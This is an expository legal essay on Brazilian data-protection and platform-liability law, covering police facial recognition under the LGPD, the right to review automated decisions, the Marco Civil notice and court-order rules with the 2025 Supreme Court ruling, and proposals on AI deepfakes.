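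The Chamber of Deputies appointed a commission of jurists in November 2019 to draft the separate law, and the commission delivered its text a year later. Congress had not passed it when the public defenders and CESeC published their study in May 2025. Without that law, the police can argue that neither the LGPD nor any other data law binds them. Their critics can argue that the LGPD allows the exclusion only together with a special law, so the police have no authority to scan crowds until Congress passes one. The critics' reading gives more weight to the conditions in article 4, but a citizen would need a court to enforce it.

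The word "exclusively" also limits the exception. If a metro company used the same cameras to sell advertising and to help the police, the LGPD would still apply to the advertising. The Constitution has also expressly protected personal data since 2022. It makes the state strictly liable for harm its agents cause, which should cover a wrongful arrest after a false match.

Teffé worries that databases will be used for purposes other than their original one. In a 2020 article on pandemic surveillance, which Teffé quotes in the thesis, Teffé and Anderson de Paiva Gabriel ask how anyone can guarantee that a database built to protect public health won't serve other, less noble ends. Teffé also worries in the thesis that collecting biometric data from birth would let public bodies and companies track people throughout their lives. Brazil already has a national identification programme that uses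 the electoral courts' biometric records, and people who gave their fingerprints to vote may not expect them to be used for anything else.

The Senate's version of the AI bill would ban real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions that include serving arrest warrants. Finding wanted people is a main reason police install these systems, so this exception could allow much of what the ban would otherwise prevent.

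### Biased data

Teffé and Medon warn about prejudiced data in their article on company decisions, and the warning applies equally to facial recognition cameras. Their examples include Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist and antisemitic messages within hours of its launch on Twitter.

They also quote Danilo Doneda and colleagues, who point out that the method may discriminate unintentionally because it sorts people into groups and judges each person by the group. Cleaning up the data would not prevent this.

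A police system could have both biased data and a biased method. If the police have arrested people from one neighbourhood more often, their photographs will fill more of the watch list, and people who resemble them will face more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Teffé and Medon conclude that the database matters at least as much as the algorithm, which makes it important to put the LGPD's rights and principles into practice. But article 4 removes many of those rights when the police are the ones using the data.

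### Asking for a review

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data. The article expressly covers decisions that profile someone's personality, work, consumption or credit.

Teffé's thesis mentions a lawsuit in Recife in which a student challenged a rule that required facial registration to use a discounted travel card. The student had asked the company's staff about its data protection policy and got no explanation. If another student registered and the software later failed to match their face to the card and blocked it, that student could ask for a review under article 20, but the article doesn't require a human to carry it out.

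The LGPD that Congress passed in 2018 originally required that a natural person carry out reviews of automated decisions, but a provisional measure removed that requirement in December. Congress then restored it, leaving the details to the data protection authority, which was to take account of an organisation's size and the volume of data it handled. On 8 July 2019 the president signed the amended law but vetoed this provision, and Congress let the veto stand.

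Teffé and Medon give the arguments about the veto in a footnote that quotes the journalist Cristina De Luca at length. Brasscom, an association of technology companies, had asked for the veto, arguing that compulsory human review would have a "perverse impact" on start-ups and hold back the use of AI and big data. De Luca replies that the veto takes no account of how much a decision can matter to a citizen, and that letting another algorithm review the first one makes no sense. She also reports Doneda's concern that the vetoed text could have left people without human review until the authority wrote its rules.

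The start-up argument has some force. A small online lender with ten employees couldn't reconsider all of the 50,000 applications it refuses each month, but article 20 applies only on request. If one applicant in a hundred asked, the lender would have 500 cases a month, or about 25 each working day. That is still a real burden, but the vetoed text already allowed the authority to make concessions to small companies. The argument therefore supports an exemption for start-ups much better than it supports removing the guarantee of human review for customers of the largest banks.

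A right to information remains. On request, the company must explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade secrets. If it refuses because of secrecy, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. Teffé and Medon attribute to "part of the scholarship" the view that article 20 contains, to some extent, a "right to explanation". Teffé and Viola, writing in the same year, simply say that the article establishes one. The difference matters to the student with the blocked card, who needs to know why the software rejected this particular face. A general description of how it compares faces might satisfy the article's wording without answering that question.

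Teffé and Medon compare the Brazilian rule with the preamble to the EU's data protection regulation, which calls for human intervention, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision. The preamble also says that such decisions should not concern children. They note that the Brazilian law lacks this precaution, and many holders of student travel cards are children.

Another gap is that article 20 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. At Bonsucesso, a camera apparently picked out the man but police officers decided to stop him, so the article might not have helped even without the public-security exception. A company could avoid the article by having an employee approve every result without looking at it. The Senate's version of the AI bill would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, but the extent of that right would depend on the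 context, the risk and the state of the technology.

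## Images of a person online and the liability of platforms

Suppose a woman sends her boyfriend a nude photograph of herself. They break up, he posts it on a social network with her name, and within a day strangers have copied it to other accounts. She has a claim against him under the Civil Code's ordinary fault rule, but it may be worth little if he has no money or used an anonymous account. She most urgently needs the platform to take the photograph down. The rule on when a platform must do so has changed twice since 2014.

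In *Direito à imagem na internet*, Teffé (2018) describes the unauthorised publication of women's intimate photographs and videos as a recurring problem. "Revenge porn" is only one form of it, since the person who publishes them may want money or attention instead.

### A right that does not depend on secrecy or reputation

Teffé starts with the right to one's image, treating it as a personality right in itself because an image reflects a person's existence. Teffé wants the law to protect this right broadly, through both compensation and preventive court orders.

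The boyfriend's post probably violates three of the woman's rights, because it exposes something private, may damage her reputation, and uses her likeness without permission. The claim based on her image depends on whether she agreed to this use, and she agreed only to send the photograph to one man, not to have it published. A platform's lawyers might argue that her privacy claim is weak because she has posted similar photographs herself, or that nobody nowadays thinks less of a person for appearing naked in a photograph, but neither argument is relevant to the claim based on her image.

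Teffé discusses uses of a person's image that need no prior permission. When the right to one's image conflicts with freedom of expression or information, a judge has to weigh the two on the facts and decide which should prevail, guided by human dignity.

Teffé and Moraes (2017), in *Redes sociais virtuais*, explain why neither free expression nor personality rights should start with an advantage. Several scholars think the Marco Civil puts free expression first, since it is the only foundation named in the opening words of article 2 and the first principle in article 3. Some Supreme Court judges have taken a similar view of the Constitution. Luiz Fux, for example, would give free expression more initial weight when balancing it against other rights. Teffé and Moraes accept that the Marco Civil values free expression highly, which they find natural in a law so closely tied to it. But they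 argue that the Constitution ranks no fundamental right above another, so an ordinary statute cannot create a general and permanent preference. They quote the constitutional scholar Ingo Sarlet, who thinks Brazil is closer to Germany than to the United States here because the Brazilian Constitution expressly protects privacy, honour and image, and guarantees compensation for violations of these rights.

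Teffé and Moraes add that no decision may go against human dignity. This doesn't help much in a hard case, because they also regard free expression as a condition for developing one's personality, so both sides can appeal to dignity.

Teffé later wrote a chapter on criteria for this weighing in *Direito e Mídia*, which she co-edited with Anderson Schreiber. The best-known list in Brazil comes from a 2004 article by Luís Roberto Barroso, who later joined the Supreme Court and does give free expression priority. Barroso asks, among other things, whether the information is true, whether the publisher obtained it lawfully, whether the person is a public figure, where the event took place and whether the public has an interest in knowing. If a newspaper photographs a minister taking a bribe in a restaurant, almost every answer favours the newspaper. In the woman's case, the boyfriend can say only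 that the photograph is genuine and that she gave it to him.

Barroso also prefers compensation after publication to a ban on publishing, but he accepts a ban in the rare cases where compensation can't repair the harm. A nude photograph on thousands of phones is a clear example. The dispute over priority therefore hardly affects her photograph, but it matters much more for insults, rumours and embarrassing pictures of public figures.

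### From a complaint to a court order

Before the Marco Civil, judges had to work out a platform's duties from general law. Teffé and Moraes describe the case of Rubens Barrichello, a Formula One driver who sued Google over 348 fake profiles and 91 groups on its social network Orkut. One group was called "Barrichello is a slug". The São Paulo court awarded him R$200,000, partly because Google had taken twelve days to remove fake profiles after he reported them. On appeal, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, refused to make platforms check every post in advance, which it considered a form of censorship. But it required platforms to remove unlawful content within 24 hours of learning about it, and let the award stand.

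Article 19 of the Marco Civil, in force from June 2014, replaced this approach for most content. It made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Suppose a user falsely wrote that a dentist reused needles, and the platform ignored the dentist's complaint. If the dentist sued and won a removal order six months later, the platform would owe nothing for those six months as long as it removed the post by the deadline. If it missed the deadline, it would be liable for its own fault in failing to act.

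Teffé and Moraes point out that a platform could still remove the post voluntarily under its terms of use, and would then be responsible for its own conduct. They also infer from the article's reference to the technical limits of the service that a platform would not be liable if it proved it could not technically remove the post.

The order also has to identify the content precisely. In 2015 the family of the singer Cristiano Araújo asked a court to stop Google and Facebook from spreading images of his body, including pictures of the autopsy. The judge ordered the companies to take every suitable measure, but the appeal court in Goiás found the order unenforceable against Google because it did not include the images' exact locations. YouTube would have to remove a video only after the family had supplied the link and the judge had checked it, so the family would have to search for the pictures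 copy by copy.

### Whether a judge should decide first

The case for requiring a court order rests largely on incentives. If a complaint were enough to make a platform liable, the platform would risk paying damages for every unlawful post it left up but would seldom pay for removing a lawful one. It would have good reason to delete an accurate report about a corrupt mayor as soon as the mayor complained. Teffé and Moraes cite Marcel Leonardi, a Brazilian internet lawyer, on the American copyright system, in which platforms remove material after a private notice. People have used such notices to suppress social criticism and even material in the public domain.

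They also report arguments by Carlos Affonso Souza, who co-supervised Teffé's master's dissertation. Souza thinks that companies would apply subjective criteria, that fear of lawsuits would discourage new services, and that courts have more legitimacy to set limits on speech.

Critics reply that posts spread much faster than courts work, and that the harm from a privacy violation may be irreparable by the time a judge rules. Schreiber considers article 19 unconstitutional, partly because it exempts copyright from the court-order rule and so may treat a record company better than a person whose dignity is under attack.

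Another critic, Rony Vainzof, finds the rule incoherent because people must already obey court orders or face fines or prosecution. If a platform owes nothing until an order arrives, article 19 adds little to those penalties, and the platform bears none of the loss that builds up during the lawsuit.

The incentive argument is convincing when a post's lawfulness depends on disputed facts, as in the mayor example. It has almost no force for the nude photograph, because the public loses nothing if a platform removes such an image by mistake.

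Teffé and Moraes report most of these arguments without answering each one, but they judge the law favourably overall. They conclude in the Portuguese abstract that the Marco Civil created adequate but insufficient tools for protecting people online. In the English abstract they are more positive about the liability rule and suggest that the legislator acted "fairly and properly". This approval fits a little awkwardly with their argument that no statute can settle a conflict between fundamental rights in advance, because article 19 leaves the post online while the parties argue. The best reply is that the article decides only who judges the conflict and leaves the judge free to rule either way.

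### When the victim's notice is enough

Congress made an exception for pictures like the woman's. Under article 21, she or her legal representative can notify the platform directly, without a judge first ruling that the photograph is unlawful. The notice must identify the material and allow the platform to check that she is entitled to make the request. The boyfriend's motive makes no difference. If the platform then fails to act diligently, within its technical limits, it is liable for the violation of her intimacy. Its liability is "subsidiary", which means that the boyfriend is liable first.

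Teffé's article on intimate images starts from the hypothesis that Brazilian law can protect a person's image online, even when the image is intimate, and presents the Marco Civil as an addition to existing protections. This fits the joint article's conclusion that the legal tools are adequate though incomplete.

Article 21 covers only nudity and sexual acts "of a private character", so a photograph of the woman asleep in her underwear might not qualify. In December 2021 the Superior Court of Justice refused to apply it to nude photographs that a model had posed for commercially. The model therefore needed a court order, even though she had lost control of her image just as the woman had.

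### The 2025 ruling

Teffé kept writing about these rules, publishing an article with Souza in 2018 on how the Superior Court of Justice was applying the Marco Civil and a piece for Migalhas in 2023 on article 19. Teffé also co-wrote a friend-of-the-court brief in 2018 for Extraordinary Appeal 1037396, the case on whether article 19 was constitutional. Such a brief presents the position of the organisation that files it, so it is weaker evidence of Teffé's own view than a signed article.

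The Supreme Federal Court decided the appeal in June 2025, together with a similar one. It held article 19 partly unconstitutional because the court-order rule gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, the notice rule of article 21 applies to crimes and other unlawful acts in general and to fake accounts. The Court kept the court-order rule for crimes against honour, such as defamation, and for email and private messages. It presumed platforms liable for unlawful content in paid advertisements and in posts spread by bot networks, but ruled out strict liability.

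The Court also recognised a duty of care where serious illegal content circulates on a massive scale. The content it listed includes crimes against women because of their sex. A platform breaches this duty through a systemic failure, so overlooking one photograph isn't enough.

Costa, Brito Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil*, distinguish two ways of understanding a duty of care. Under the first, a court holds a platform liable after a failure has harmed someone. Under the second, the law sets out practices that platforms must follow, and a specialised regulator can punish them for falling short even without proof of harm. Such a regulator could fine a platform for taking a week to get complaints to a human reviewer, even before the woman's photograph appears there. Most of the Brazilian debate follows the first approach, but Costa and colleagues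 urge Congress to legislate for the second and to create or designate an independent regulator.

In 2017, Teffé and Moraes approved of the rule that a judge normally had to decide before a platform could be held liable. The ruling makes that requirement the exception. But liability still depends on fault, and the Court's reasoning is close to Teffé and Moraes's argument that free expression has no permanent priority over other rights.

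Little changed for the woman's nude photograph, because her notice was already enough. She gains more if the boyfriend also creates a fake profile in her name or posts the picture of her in her underwear. Once a court has found a post offensive, social networks must also remove identical copies after a notice, without a new court order for each one. This would have made the task of Araújo's family easier.

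The exception for honour makes the distinction between image and honour more important in practice. Suppose the boyfriend posts an ordinary portrait of the woman with a caption that calls her a prostitute. If she complains about the caption, it looks like a crime against honour, and the platform can wait for a court order without becoming liable. If she complains that he used her portrait without permission, a notice should be enough to make the platform liable if it doesn't remove the post. Her lawyer therefore has a reason to rely on the portrait, and judges will have to decide whether this gets around the exception.

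### Pictures that no camera took

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, a chatbot on the platform, to show the women in bikinis, often in sexual poses. In January 2026 Brazil's data protection authority, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat recommended that X prevent this. *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, by the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais, the Brazilian presidency's digital policy office, discusses the episode and presents the proposals of a working group the office set up. The group's members included Filipe Medon, Schreiber and Caitlin Mulholland, but not Teffé.

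The report cites the firm Security Hero, which counted 21,019 pornographic deepfake videos online in 2023, up from about 3,725 a year earlier. Women made up 99% of the people targeted. These numbers are a poor guide to the present scale because they predate the Grok episode, and image generators have become much easier to use since.

Suppose the boyfriend never had a nude photograph and uses AI to make one from the woman's holiday pictures. Her image claim is almost the same, since he is still using her likeness without her consent. Her privacy and reputation claims are harder to make. The picture reveals no fact about her body or private life, and if it is labeled as AI-generated, viewers may not think any less of her. She may still feel just as humiliated. Teffé's approach works well here because it protects a person's image separately from secrecy and reputation.

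Article 21 fits this case less well because it refers to the "participants" in private scenes, and the woman didn't participate in a scene that never happened. A court could read the article more broadly in view of its purpose, but the 2025 ruling makes that less necessary because a notice is now enough for crimes in general. Since 2018 the Penal Code has punished anyone who makes a montage that places a person in an intimate nude or sexual scene. In April 2025 Congress also increased the penalty for psychological violence against women by half when the offender uses AI.

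The Court's rule on copies helps less. It covers identical content, and a user can generate a slightly different picture every few seconds.

Articles 19 and 21 deal with content created by third parties, which makes them hard to apply to Grok. If a user types a request and the platform's own chatbot makes and posts the picture, the company can't easily claim that it only hosted someone else's work. A Brazilian court might instead apply the general rules on suppliers of AI systems, perhaps including strict liability for a defective service.

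### A copied voice

If a fraudster clones the woman's voice from her videos and uses it to advertise an online casino, she can make much the same claim about unauthorised use, because the Constitution mentions the reproduction of a person's voice alongside their image. The original article 21 would not have helped her, because the advertisement contains no nudity. Since the 2025 ruling, she can send a notice, and if the fraudster paid the platform to show the advertisement, the platform is also presumed liable. These rules do not cover a fraudster who uses the voice to phone her mother and ask for money, because no platform publishes the call.

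The Secretaria de Políticas Digitais gives a real example of such advertising, a fake video of the footballer Ronaldo that directed people to an online gambling game. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published its decision on the video in June 2025.

A comedian who imitates the president has a much better free-expression argument than a fraudster does. The weighing that Teffé and Moraes describe still matters here, but accurate cloning makes it more important than before for a judge to know whether the audience could tell that the president had not said those words.

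### What the working group proposes

The Senate's version of the AI bill has no specific rules on deepfakes, though its section on copyright requires AI systems to respect personality rights when they use a person's image or voice. The Secretaria de Políticas Digitais wants to add the right to image to the bill's general list of rights, with protection for free expression.

The Senate's text also requires technical markers that show where synthetic content came from, but this duty falls under the rules for high-risk systems, which don't cover most image generators. The secretariat would extend it to general-purpose and generative systems. These systems would have to add a label that people can see, a marker that machines can read, and a cryptographic signature or similar technology that lets the public check a file's origin. Under a separate proposal, the marker would also record whether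 the person shown had consented, with an exception for satire, parody and criticism of public figures.

The secretariat favours banning any system that makes sexual images of children possible, even if its developer intended another use and the child is invented. The working group considered a similar ban for nude images of adults, but decided against it because the film industry and sex workers may have legitimate uses for them. Its proposal would oblige developers to require free, express and informed consent from the person shown, let that person withdraw it, and identify the user responsible.

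The report suggests at one point that a system could check consent by letting users indicate that the woman had agreed, but this would hardly stop the boyfriend. Under a stricter alternative in the report, a provider that can't verify consent must refuse to make the picture, but may let users who have proved their identity make such pictures of themselves. This would protect the woman better, because identifying the boyfriend helps her sue him only afterwards, and withdrawing consent doesn't remove copies that other people have already saved.

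Even the stricter check would not stop him from running a freely available model on his own computer. She would have to wait until he posted the picture and then send the platform a notice.
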